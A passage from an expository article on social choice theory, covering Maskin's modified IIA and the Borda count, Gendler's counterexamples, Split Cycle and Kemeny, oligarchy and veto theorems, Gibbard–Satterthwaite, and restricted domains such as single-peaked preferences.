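Without the second requirement, this condition would be Arrow's IIA. *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020) proposed an earlier version that applied only if the same candidates, not merely the same number, lay between x and y. The two versions are the same when there are three candidates.

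Modified IIA still excludes plurality and runoffs. In the primary example, Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump on any ballot, before or after his supporters move him, so modified IIA requires the order of Kasich and Trump to stay the same. The Borda count meets this requirement, since Kasich leads Trump by 20 points per 100 voters in both profiles. More generally, a voter's contribution to the difference between two candidates' Borda totals depends only on which of the two the voter ranks higher and how many others lie between them.

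Maskin's theorem states that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that meets modified IIA together with six other conditions. His electorate is a continuum, so only the shares of voters with each ranking matter, and ballots contain no ties. Three of the other conditions are unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality. The remaining three are:

- Positive responsiveness: as in May's theorem, extra support for x against y never hurts x and breaks a tie in x's favour. Maskin requires this only when every voter ranks x or y first, so that even plurality and instant-runoff voting comply.
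- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups of voters all produce the same group ranking, without ties, the candidate at the top of it is also at the top for the combined electorate.
- Continuity: if x is level with or above y in a series of profiles that approach a limit, the same holds at the limit. This stops a rule from treating a single profile as a special case.

These conditions imply Pareto and non-dictatorship. Almost all familiar rules meet the six conditions other than modified IIA, though pairwise majority fails unrestricted domain because it can produce cycles. Modified IIA therefore distinguishes the Borda count from other standard rules.

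The proof for three candidates starts from profiles where symmetry forces a tie. If one third of voters rank the candidates xyz, one third yzx, and one third zxy, anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie. Here two thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. By modified IIA, x and y must tie in every other profile with those proportions. Exchanging x and y gives a second kind of tie. Two more kinds arise when half the voters rank x above y and half rank y above x, either all by one place or all by two.

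Let p₂ and p₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and let q₂ and q₁ be the corresponding shares for y above x. Under the Borda count, x and y tie when

2p₂ + p₁ = 2q₂ + q₁.

For the comparison between x and y, every profile that satisfies this equation is a mixture of the four symmetric ties. It remains to show that combining groups that tie produces another tie.

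This argument relies mainly on ranking consistency, which applies only to groups whose rankings have no ties. Maskin therefore changes a few ballots in each group so that every group ranks x first, y second and z third. By ranking consistency, the combined electorate then ranks x first. Changing a few ballots in the other direction puts y first. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity forces a tie between x and y. The rule therefore ties x and y whenever the Borda count does, and positive responsiveness makes it agree with the Borda count in every other profile. Induction on the number of candidates completes the proof.

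### Gendler's counterexamples

With three candidates, the theorem fails without ranking consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs a rule that meets all the other conditions but sometimes reverses the Borda ranking.

The six possible rankings fall into two families. One contains x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. The other contains x, z, y; z, y, x; and y, x, z. Moving the first candidate in a ranking to the end gives another ranking in the same family. Gendler's rule counts Borda points separately in each family, multiplies each family's points by the sum of 2 and its share of the electorate, and adds the results. Voters in the family with more voters therefore count for somewhat more.

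This rule satisfies modified IIA because, with three candidates, the order of x and y on a voter's ballot and the gap between them determine which family the voter belongs to. A voter who ranks x one place above y, or y two places above x, belongs to the first family. A voter who ranks x two places above y, or y one place above x, belongs to the second.

In Gendler's example with 31 voters, 19 rank x one place above y, 4 rank y one place above x, and 8 rank y two places above x. The Borda count puts y ahead by one point, since 4 + 16 is one more than 19. The first family has 27 voters, who give x a lead of 3, and the second has 4 voters, who give y a lead of 4. Gendler multiplies these leads by weights of 89/31 and 66/31. Since 89 × 3 = 267 and 66 × 4 = 264, x finishes narrowly ahead.

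Combining this electorate with another shows what ranking consistency adds. Suppose that 19 of the 31 voters rank x, y, z; 4 rank y, x, z; and 8 rank y, z, x. In a second group of 31, 10 rank x, z, y; 16 rank y, x, z; 3 rank y, z, x; and 2 rank x, y, z. Gendler's rule ranks x first, y second and z third in each group, but it ranks y first when the two groups vote together.

| Electorate | First family: voters, lead of x over y | Second family: voters, lead of x over y | Winner |
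|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 27, +3 | 4, −4 | x |
| Second group | 5, −4 | 26, +4 | x |
| Both groups | 32, −1 | 30, 0 | y |

In each group, x wins because the family that favours x is larger and so has more weight. When the groups combine, the families are almost the same size, so this advantage disappears. Ranking consistency excludes this result but is much weaker than Young's condition about shared winners, which leaves only positional scoring rules. Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and instant-runoff voting satisfy ranking consistency.

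Gendler (2024) proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with four or more candidates, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. The proof covers both finite and infinite electorates and does not require ranking consistency or continuity. For finite electorates, dropping Pareto allows only two more rules, the reverse of the Borda ranking and a permanent tie among all candidates.

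The three-candidate exception disappears with a fourth candidate partly because more candidates allow more chains of comparisons. If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x must tie with z. Gendler repeatedly splits each voter's gap between two candidates into two steps through a third, so that both steps lead to comparisons already known to be ties. The steps can point in opposite directions. For example, a lead of one place can become a lead of three places followed by a deficit of two. With four candidates, there are enough ways to split the gaps to reach every Borda tie. The exception also depends on being able to identify a voter's family from the gap between two candidates, which is no longer possible with a fourth.

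### Replies and extensions

Maskin asked whether his theorem would hold for a finite number of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) showed that it does if a new condition replaces continuity, which has no direct meaning for a finite electorate. The new condition requires that a small change in the voters' preferences not affect the result too much. For ballots with ties, *The Borda Count with Weak Preference* (Ivanov, 2021) showed that a version of the Borda count meets a form of modified IIA extended to such ballots.

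*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about the theorem, suggests the name "middle IIA" and concludes that only the Borda count both measures intensity and avoids spoilers. Whether the Borda count avoids spoilers depends on what counts as one. Under Maskin's definition, a candidate is a spoiler if the order of two others changes when some voters move that candidate from the bottom of their ballots to the top. The definition does not cover a candidate who enters in the middle.

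In Maskin's own example with 45% and 55% of the voters, y beats x by 55 to 45 if z doesn't run, but x wins the Borda count if z does, even though z finishes last. Holliday and Pacuit, in their work on a rule called Split Cycle, call candidate A a spoiler if B would have won without A, a majority prefers B to A, and neither wins when A runs. By this definition z is a spoiler, since y would have won without z, 55% prefer y to z, and neither is elected. Modified IIA therefore prevents vote splitting as in the primary example, but not every effect people mean when they complain about spoilers.

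Every voter in this profile ranks z directly below x, so z could be a weaker candidate from the same party. A party that would lose a two-way race by 45 to 55 can win under the Borda count by nominating a second candidate whom nobody prefers to its first. If z is already running and the party's supporters truly rank the candidates x, y, z, they can also make x win by reporting x, z, y. A rule that treats these ballots as evidence of strong feelings cannot distinguish sincere ballots from tactical ones. Exchangeability is also hard to defend if parties choose their candidates with the voting rule in mind.

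Nitzan and Nitzan tried to measure how much each method ignores when majority rule and the Borda count disagree about two candidates. Majority rule ignores a lead in Borda score, which they measure as a share of the higher score. The Borda count ignores the majority's lead in voters, which they measure as a share of the majority. In the 45–55 profile, majority rule ignores 35/145, or about 24%, and the Borda count ignores 10/55, or about 18%, which favours Borda. In expectation, however, they find that majority rule ignores less. An analogous comparison favours plurality over majority rule, which few supporters of Borda or Condorcet would accept, so the result depends heavily on whether these are the right quantities to compare.

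Another response is to remove candidates with low Borda scores, recount among those who remain, and repeat. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) studies such rules. Baldwin's rule removes the lowest scorer each time, and Nanson's removes everyone whose score is average or below. Both always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 45–55 profile they remove z, and y then beats x. Goto and Nakada derive this agreement with Condorcet from adapted versions of Young's conditions for the Borda count, rather than assuming it. With four or more candidates, however, both rules violate modified IIA. They satisfy unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, and for finite electorates only the Borda count, its reverse and the permanent tie satisfy those conditions together with modified IIA.

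### Weaker conditions that keep majority comparisons

Two other ways of relaxing IIA give no weight to how many candidates a voter ranks between x and y. Both start with head-to-head majorities and let a third candidate affect the ranking of x and y only in particular circumstances.

In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick showed that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, a consistency condition and a form of Condorcet's principle. Young later gave a version of this result based on local independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires candidates in neighbouring places in the group ranking to keep the same order if the election is held among them alone. In particular, removing the last-placed candidate should never change the order of the others.

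The Borda count violates local independence. In the 45–55 profile it ranks x, y, z, but if z drops out, y moves above x. Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence because it chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. Reordering a block of adjacent candidates changes only the disagreements within that block, so if another order of the block had fewer disagreements, the whole ranking would too, and the rule would have chosen it instead. Young showed that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies local independence, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and reinforcement. Reinforcement requires that if a rule gives the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also gives that ranking for the groups combined.

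Under local independence, a candidate who finishes between two others can still affect their order. In the earlier cycle with groups of 40, 35 and 25 voters, Kemeny's rule ranks A, B, C. If C withdraws, A still beats B, as local independence requires. If B, who finished second, withdraws instead, C beats A by 60 to 40 and becomes the winner.

The second approach is Holliday and Pacuit's coherent IIA, introduced in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2021). They ask when one candidate should defeat another, without requiring the defeats to form a complete ranking. Suppose x defeats y in one profile. In a second profile, every voter ranks x against y as before, but some other candidates may have left, and some head-to-head margins between other pairs may have shrunk or vanished. Coherent IIA requires that x still defeat y. Arrow's condition also requires this when candidates join or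 margins grow. Coherent IIA does not, because those changes can create or strengthen a majority cycle, and a cycle is a reason to doubt whether a narrow majority should be decisive.

This leads to Split Cycle, a rule that disregards the victory with the smallest margin in each majority cycle. Under this rule, x defeats y if x's victory over y is never disregarded. In the cycle above, C's victory over A has the smallest margin and is disregarded, so A is the only undefeated candidate and wins. If B had not run, there would have been no cycle, and C would have defeated A.

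C would therefore have won without B, but B is not a spoiler under Holliday and Pacuit's definition because a majority prefers B to C. Split Cycle meets coherent IIA and five widely accepted conditions, including that at least one candidate must always be undefeated. Other rules can also meet all six, but Holliday and Pacuit proved that any such rule recognises only defeats that Split Cycle also recognises.

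The three weaker conditions recommend different winners in these examples:

| Condition | What can affect the order of x and y | Rule | Winner, 45–55 profile | Winner, cycle of 40, 35 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified IIA | How many candidates each voter ranks between them | Borda | x | B |
| Local independence | Candidates who finish between them | Kemeny | y | A |
| Coherent IIA | Majority cycles that include them | Split Cycle | y | A |

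The choice depends mainly on whether the gap between two candidates on a ballot is good evidence of how much the voter cares, and whether such gaps are comparable between voters. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to let 45 voters with a wide gap outweigh 55 with a narrow one. Otherwise, there is reason to follow the majority, at least where there is no cycle. The answer may vary with the setting. A committee that ranks research proposals written by outsiders can plausibly treat the options as exchangeable, but parties that choose the candidates in an election have a reason to add names that widen the gaps.

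## Whether a group needs a complete and consistent ranking

Arrow required the group's preferences to form a ranking because he thought collective choices should be made rationally. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group is not a person. Individuals have aims and can pursue them consistently, but a group decision is only what results when a voting rule combines their separate choices. With Gordon Tullock, Buchanan repeated the argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter now online as Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They saw no reason to expect or want order in such results unless one believes that society is an organism with its own purposes. In 1954 Buchanan had even welcomed cycles, because they prevent any one majority from imposing its choice permanently.

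Arrow answered in the second edition of his book that transitivity makes the result independent of the path that leads to it. Suppose the three equal groups in Condorcet's example vote in two rounds, and the winner of the first round meets the remaining candidate in the second. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, the final winner is A, and if C meets A first, it is B, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the winner.

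This reply does not require treating the group as a person, since voters themselves can object to an arbitrary agenda. But it applies only to groups that decide in stages, because a group that counts Borda points once, for the full list of candidates, has no order of voting to manipulate.

The reply also supports a weaker condition than Arrow's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott, rather than Arrow, developed the idea in 1973. Plott imagined a group that divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the options that remain. A procedure is path independent if the final choice is the same however the group divides the options. Plott showed that path independence does not require full transitivity. Transitive strict preferences are enough, even if the group's ties are not transitive.

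### Transitive preferences, intransitive ties

The unanimity rule satisfies this weaker condition. It puts one candidate above another if every voter agrees, and otherwise declares a tie. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x is above y. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so z ties with both. This is not a ranking in Arrow's sense, because two candidates tied with z should also be tied with each other. But the group's strict preferences are always transitive, because if every voter prefers x to y and y to z, every voter prefers x to z.

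The rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Amartya Sen used this kind of example in 1969 to show that those conditions are compatible with the weaker requirement, but he did not recommend the rule. A single dissenter among a million voters is enough to produce a tie, and in Condorcet's example all three candidates tie.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the same year that every other such rule has a similar defect. Each has a unique set of voters, the oligarchs. The group prefers one candidate to another if all the oligarchs do, and is indifferent between the two if the oligarchs disagree. If there is only one oligarch, that voter is a dictator. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), which remained unpublished for decades, Gibbard called this arrangement a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to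 block its business.

For ballots without ties, the proof adapts the earlier argument about decisive sets, which prevail whenever their members agree. The step that extends a set's power from one pair to every pair uses only strict preferences, so it still works. The step that reduces a decisive set to one voter needs transitive ties, so it fails. One can show instead that if two sets G and H are decisive, the voters who belong to both are decisive too:

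| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both G and H | x | y | z |
| In G only | z | x | y |
| In H only | y | z | x |
| In neither | z | y | x |

All of G prefers x to y, and all of H prefers y to z, so the group ranks x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. Only the voters in both sets prefer x to z, so they can decide this pair on their own, and therefore every pair. There must be at least one such voter, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x, and ranking x above z would violate the Pareto condition.

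Repeating the argument shows that the voters who belong to every decisive set, called the oligarchs, are themselves a decisive set. Each oligarch has a veto, meaning that the group never ranks y above x when that oligarch strictly prefers x to y. If it did, the voters who prefer y to x would form a decisive set without that oligarch, which is impossible.

If a rule treats all voters alike, everyone must be an oligarch, and the only possible rule is unanimity. A smaller oligarchy makes more decisions but gives everyone else less power. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that if there are at least three voters and the rule must also satisfy May's positive responsiveness, only a dictatorship is possible. Positive responsiveness requires that a voter can break a tie by changing sides, but when two oligarchs disagree, they force a tie that no third voter can break.

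Giving up completeness leads to much the same result. In the two-voter example, the group could leave z unranked instead of declaring ties. Its only judgment would then be that x is above y, which violates no form of transitivity. But such rules still give power to an oligarchy, and any pair its members disagree about is left unranked. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* shows that, with at least four candidates, some voters keep their vetoes even under a weaker form of IIA. This form allows a strict group preference between two candidates in one profile to become a tie in another, even though each voter ranks the two candidates the same way in both profiles.

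### No cycles

A group can choose from a finite list as long as its strict preferences contain no cycles, because then at least one candidate has no other candidate above it. This requirement, called acyclicity, is weaker than transitivity of strict preferences because it allows the group to rank x above y and y above z while x and z tie.

Some acyclic rules have no oligarchy. With three candidates, suppose a rule ranks x above y if more than two thirds of the voters prefer x to y, and declares a tie otherwise. A cycle would require three such majorities, each leaving out less than a third of the voters. Some voter would then belong to all three and have cyclic preferences, which is impossible because each voter ranks the candidates consistently. The rule satisfies Pareto and IIA, and it treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. With four or more voters, no single voter has a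 veto.

This improves on oligarchy, but less so as candidates are added. By the same argument, with m candidates the rule requires a majority of more than (m − 1)/m. For ten candidates that is more than 90%, and the earlier example with ten voters shows that exactly 90% is not enough. Once there are as many candidates as voters, the rule requires unanimity, so every voter has a veto again.

Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that this problem is not limited to supermajority rules. Suppose an acyclic rule with m candidates satisfies IIA, neutrality and monotonicity (extra support never hurts a candidate). Then however the voters are divided into m groups, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, no group needs more than one member, so some individual has a veto.

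If none of the groups had a veto, the rest of the electorate could overrule any one group, and by neutrality it could do so on every pair. If the groups' rankings were then rotated as in the ten-voter example, the collective preferences would contain a cycle, because each step would have the support of all but one group.

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit apply the theorem to five candidates and five equal groups of voters. If the rule also treats voters alike, any 20% of the electorate can block a decision. They add that the theorem holds even under the weaker assumption that at least one candidate is always undefeated. Their own rule, Split Cycle, avoids these vetoes because it also relaxes IIA.

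Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's second theorem does not depend on having many candidates. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, summarise it as showing that if a rule is acyclic and meets Pareto, IIA and positive responsiveness, some voter has a veto over every pair. The proof in the later literature assumes at least four voters. The two-thirds rule escapes this theorem because it violates positive responsiveness. If 60 of 100 voters prefer x to y, the rule declares a tie, and one more supporter for x does not break it.

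Without neutrality, monotonicity or positive responsiveness, vetoes can be less extensive. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) assumed only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, IIA and Pareto. They found that when candidates outnumber voters, some voter has a veto over a minimum number of pairs of candidates, though not necessarily over every pair. This minimum depends on the numbers of candidates and voters.

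Some institutions deliberately accept vetoes. In the United Nations Security Council, each of the five permanent members can block a substantive resolution, but the five together cannot pass one without votes from other members. Donald Brown called such arrangements collegial polities. They give outsiders more power than an oligarchy does, because the consent of the privileged members is necessary but not sufficient.

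### Choices without a ranking

A group could also choose from the available options without having preferences of its own. Gibbard's *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014) attributes Arrow's result mainly to the combination of independence and what he calls fixity. Fixity means that the same group preference relation determines every choice, regardless of which options are available. Without it, a group might choose x from one list and y from another, even if x and y were on both lists.

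Requiring path independence instead of a group ranking does not prevent vetoes, although Plott thought it avoided the immediate form of Arrow's result. In a 1976 paper reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura proved that with at least three voters and three options, any path-independent rule that meets Pareto and IIA for choices between two options gives some voter a veto over every pair.

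This is because path independence makes the group's strict preferences between pairs transitive. Suppose the group chooses x over y and y over z when offered only those pairs, and now must choose from all three. If it starts with y and z, it chooses y, and then chooses x over y. If it starts with x and y, it chooses x, and then must choose between x and z. Path independence requires the same result either way, so the group must choose x over z, and the oligarchy argument applies. The condition in Arrow's reply to Buchanan is therefore weaker than requiring a ranking, but still strong enough to produce vetoes.

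Suzumura and his coauthors then weakened path independence to the Chernoff condition, which requires that an option chosen from a list still be among those chosen after other options are removed. With positive responsiveness and at least four voters, some voter still has a veto.

A group can escape Arrow's result by giving up consistency between lists altogether. For example, it could hold a new Borda count for every list, using only the voters' rankings of the options on that list. With two options, this is majority rule, so it meets Pareto and the pairwise form of IIA, and nobody has a veto in an electorate of three or more. However, it violates both path independence and the Chernoff condition, because in the earlier 45–55 profile x wins only if z runs. The method has a lot to offer anyone who can accept that a loser's withdrawal may change the winner.

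### Naming only a winner

Most elections have one list of candidates and need one winner, so they raise no question of consistency between lists. But one can still ask how the winner should respond when the ballots change, and a similar impossibility then appears. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite studied two conditions in 1977:

- Unanimity: a candidate whom every voter ranks first wins.
- Monotonicity: if x wins, and the ballots then change without any candidate moving from below x to above x on any ballot, x still wins.

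The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that choose exactly one winner from three or more candidates, whatever tie-free rankings a finite group of voters submits. Any such rule that is unanimous and monotonic has a dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins.

This monotonicity condition is much stronger than the condition that extra support never hurts a candidate, because it still applies when the other candidates also change places. Plurality violates it. In the earlier example of plurality breaking IIA, B overtakes A when C's supporters move B to first place, although A was already last on their ballots. Anyone who rejects IIA because a third candidate's position can carry useful information has a similar reason to reject this monotonicity condition.

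Strategy-proofness has a more direct appeal. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever ballots the others submit. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable rule has this property, and Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved it independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem makes the same assumptions about voters, candidates and ballots as Arrow's theorem. It shows that if a rule is strategy-proof and every candidate wins under some set of ballots, the rule has a dictator.

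*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) derives this from the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, using the known equivalence of the two theorems' pairs of conditions. Suppose a rule is monotonic, but a voter whose honest ballot elects y can elect x, whom they prefer, with a false one. If the voter instead submits the honest ranking with x moved to the top, x must win, because no candidate has moved above x compared with the false ballot. But y must also win, because no candidate has moved above y compared with the honest ballot, which already ranked x above y. Only one of them can win, so the false ballot cannot have helped.

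Conversely, suppose a rule is strategy-proof, x wins, and one voter changes their ballot without moving anyone from below x to above x. If the winner changes to some y who was above x on the old ballot, a voter with the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If y was below x, y is still below x, and a voter with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. So the winner cannot change. Repeating the argument for each voter proves monotonicity. If every candidate can win under some set of ballots, unanimity follows, because moving a winning candidate to the top of every ballot keeps that candidate winning.

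These theorems do not mention a group ranking, but any rule that meets their conditions yields one. Candidate x ranks above y if x wins after both move to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them unchanged. Unanimity and monotonicity guarantee that one of the two wins and that only the voters' preferences between them matter, so the comparisons meet Pareto and IIA. The comparisons also cannot form a cycle, because if x wins when x, y and z are all at the top, x still wins when y or z moves down, and so ranks above both. By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator. The rule elects the candidate at the top of the ranking, so the dictator's first choice always wins. A rule that picks only a winner therefore avoids Arrow's theorem only if it violates monotonicity, which leaves it open to manipulation in some profile.

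The Borda count is one such rule. Suppose three voters have these honest rankings of four candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |

B wins with 8 points, against 7 for A, 3 for C and 0 for D. If the first voter moves B, their true second choice, to last place and submits A > C > D > B, then B falls to 6 points. A still has 7, so the first voter's favourite wins.

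The other two can retaliate by both submitting B, C, D, A. B and C then tie with 6 points, although every voter honestly ranks C third. Suzumura (2001), in *Introduction Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, recounts the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1812 warning that voters who put their favourite's strongest rivals last give an advantage to mediocre candidates. Borda had already answered this objection by saying that his method was "only intended for honest men".

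The possibility of manipulation is a smaller defect than a dictator or a universal veto. A voter who wants to manipulate the result needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that opportunities to do so exist, but not that they are common. Many rules, including Borda and the Condorcet methods, are therefore usable for an election that needs only a winner and not a group ranking, if voters can tolerate some risk of strategic voting.

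## Whether a rule must handle every possible set of preferences

In 1950, Arrow himself avoided the impossibility by dropping unrestricted domain, since majority comparisons meet his other conditions whenever they produce a consistent ranking. Theorists have therefore looked for preference patterns that rule out cycles, and for evidence of how often cycles occur in real ballots.

### Candidates on a line

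The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the best-known restriction in 1948, two years before Arrow's theorem. It assumes that the candidates stand in a fixed order from left to right and that every voter's ranking is single-peaked, meaning that candidates get steadily worse for the voter as one moves away from their favourite in either direction. In other words, if one candidate stands between two others, no voter ranks the middle one below both.

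In the 2000 US presidential election, the order from left to right was Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan. A Gore supporter might rank either Nader or Bush second, but would be unlikely to rank Buchanan second, because Bush stands between them. With m candidates, only 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked, because last place must go to a candidate at one end of the line, next-to-last place to a candidate at one end of those remaining, and so on. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four candidates are therefore single-peaked, and only 512 of the more than 3.6 million rankings of ten.

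Here is an example with five voters and four candidates, who stand in the order A, B, C, D:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 4 | C | B | A | D |
| 5 | D | C | B | A |

From left to right, the voters' favourites are A, A, B, C and D. The median (middle) voter is voter 3, whose favourite is B. B beats both A and C by 3 to 2, and D by 4 to 1. Plurality would elect A, who loses to both B and C.

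Black showed that the median voter's favourite beats every rival whenever the number of voters is odd. Call this favourite x, and let y be a rival to the right. The median voter and everyone further left have their favourites at x or to the left of it. Moving right from any of those favourites, one reaches x before y, so these voters, who form a majority, all prefer x to y. The mirror-image argument covers rivals to the left.

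Arrow's conditions require a ranking of all the candidates, not only a winner. Among any three candidates the ballots are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they cannot form a cycle. With an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, any longer cycle would imply a cycle among some three candidates, so majority comparisons always produce a full ranking, which in the example is B, C, A, D. Pareto and IIA hold, as they always do for majority comparisons. There is no dictator, because a majority can overrule even the median voter, who prefers D to A here but loses on that pair by 3 to 2.

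An even number of voters can be a problem because ties need not be transitive, as in the earlier example of two voters who rank x, y, z and z, x, y.

The restriction also removes the problem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite found, because no voter can gain by misreporting if the rule elects the median favourite. Suppose B wins and voter 5 would like a winner further to the right. Naming C instead of D leaves the median where it is, and naming A moves it to the left, which voter 5 likes even less.

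### Value restriction

In 1966 Sen gave a more general condition that prevents cycles, called value restriction. It requires that among any three candidates, there is one whom no voter ranks first, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. Single-peaked ballots satisfy it because no voter ranks the candidate positioned between the other two last.

The French presidential election of 2002 came close to satisfying the condition in another way. Polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either above or below both Lionel Jospin and Jacques Chirac. Such preferences need not be single-peaked in any order, since each of the three candidates can be last on some ballots.

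To see why the condition works, suppose that majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter. A voter in both the first and second majorities must rank the options x, y, z; one in the second and third, y, z, x; and one in the third and first, z, x, y. This cycle therefore requires all three rankings to be present. The opposite cycle requires the other three: x, z, y; z, y, x; and y, x, z.

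Both cycles are excluded only if at least one ranking is missing from each set. Any ranking in the first set has exactly one candidate in the same place as any ranking in the second. If x, y, z and x, z, y are missing, for example, nobody ranks x first. There is therefore always a candidate whom nobody ranks in one of the three places (first, second or third), which is Sen's condition.

### More than one dimension

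Voters may care about several issues that do not fit on a single scale. If they care about two, such as taxes and defence spending, voters whose positions are spread around those of three candidates can hold all six possible rankings of the candidates, so value restriction fails.

When policies vary on two issues, there may be no Condorcet winner even with three voters. Suppose each voter has an ideal combination of taxes and defence spending, the three ideals form a triangle, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. No policy can lie on all three of the lines that form the triangle's sides. Moving a policy to the nearest point on a line it is not on brings it closer to both ideals on that line, so at least two of the three voters prefer the new policy. Every policy therefore loses to some other policy.

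Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a policy can generally beat all others only if voters' ideal policies balance in opposite directions around it. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without this balance, a cycle can extend across all the policies. Whoever controls the order of voting could then lead a group from one policy to almost any other, which is the danger Arrow had in mind when he defended transitivity.

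Cycles are a greater danger in a legislature, where members can propose new amendments, than in an election with a few fixed candidates. Large electorates may also be symmetric enough to make cycles unlikely. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) describes a model in which voters' positions follow a normal distribution in any number of dimensions. In this model, a candidate nearer the centre beats one further away, and the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows.

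### The rule that works on the most domains

The economist Partha Dasgupta and Maskin used restricted domains to compare voting rules. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, say that a rule works well on a set of rankings if it meets five conditions whenever all voters' preferences come from that set. Three of them are Pareto, anonymity and neutrality. The other two are:

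- IIA in Nash's form: the winner still wins if losing candidates withdraw.
- Generic decisiveness: there is exactly one winner, except when the support for one candidate over another takes one of a few exact values, such as 50%.

Dasgupta and Maskin define majority rule as electing the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there is none. They model the electorate as a continuum, which makes exact ties negligible. They use Arrow's theorem to show that no rule works well when voters can have any ranking.

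Their main theorem has two parts. The first is that if any rule works well on a domain, majority rule does too. The second is that if a rule disagrees with majority rule, other than in exact ties, on a domain where majority rule works well, then majority rule works well on some domain where the other rule does not.

| Rule | What must hold among every three candidates | Most rankings allowed, out of six |
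|---|---|---|
| Borda | All voters agree on which place one of them takes | 2 |
| Plurality | Nobody ranks one of them first | 4 |
| Majority rule | Value restriction | 4 |

Plurality and majority rule allow equally many rankings, but majority rule accepts more kinds of restriction, because the place that some candidate never takes in any voter's ranking can be first, second or last.

The proof of the first part shows that no rule works well on a domain containing all three of the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Suppose the voters are divided into n equal groups, and a candidate supported by only one group loses a two-way race. One group ranks the candidates x, y, z; another ranks them y, z, x; and the rest rank them z, x, y. Only one group prefers x to z, and only one prefers y to x. If x or y won the three-way race, then by IIA that candidate would also win a two-way race with only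 one group's support, which contradicts the assumption. So z must win. By IIA, z also beats y in a two-way race, although two groups prefer y, so the support of two groups is not enough either.

If two groups instead of one rank y, z, x, the same reasoning shows that three groups are not enough, and so on up to n − 1. But if n − 1 groups lose, the remaining group wins alone, which contradicts the starting assumption. Assuming that one group is enough leads to a contradiction in the same way.

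An example with 100 voters illustrates the second part:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | x | y | z | w |
| 49 | y | z | x | w |
| 4 | w | x | y | z |

These three rankings cannot produce a cycle, however many voters hold each one. The Condorcet winner is x, who beats y and z by 51 to 49 and would still win if other candidates withdrew. Plurality elects y with 49 first-place votes, but if w withdraws, x wins with 51. The Borda count also elects y, by 245 points to 198, but if z withdraws, x wins by 147 to 145.

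The theorem depends heavily on IIA. Without it, plurality and Borda meet the remaining four conditions on every domain, while majority rule fails whenever there is a cycle. A supporter of Borda who already rejects IIA therefore has little reason to switch to majority rule. The theorem also depends on neutrality. Without that condition, the most robust rule would be one that follows a fixed order of precedence unless the voters unanimously disagree. The theorem doesn't help to choose among Condorcet methods either, because they all agree with majority rule where it works well.

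Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) later add strategy-proofness to the other five conditions in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*. They find that if any rule meets all six on a given domain, majority rule is the only one that does. Their earlier manuscript, *Elections and Strategic Voting* (2019), also covers the case without IIA. If there are three candidates and none is always ranked first or always ranked last, only majority rule and the Borda count can meet the remaining conditions.

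### How often real ballots contain cycles

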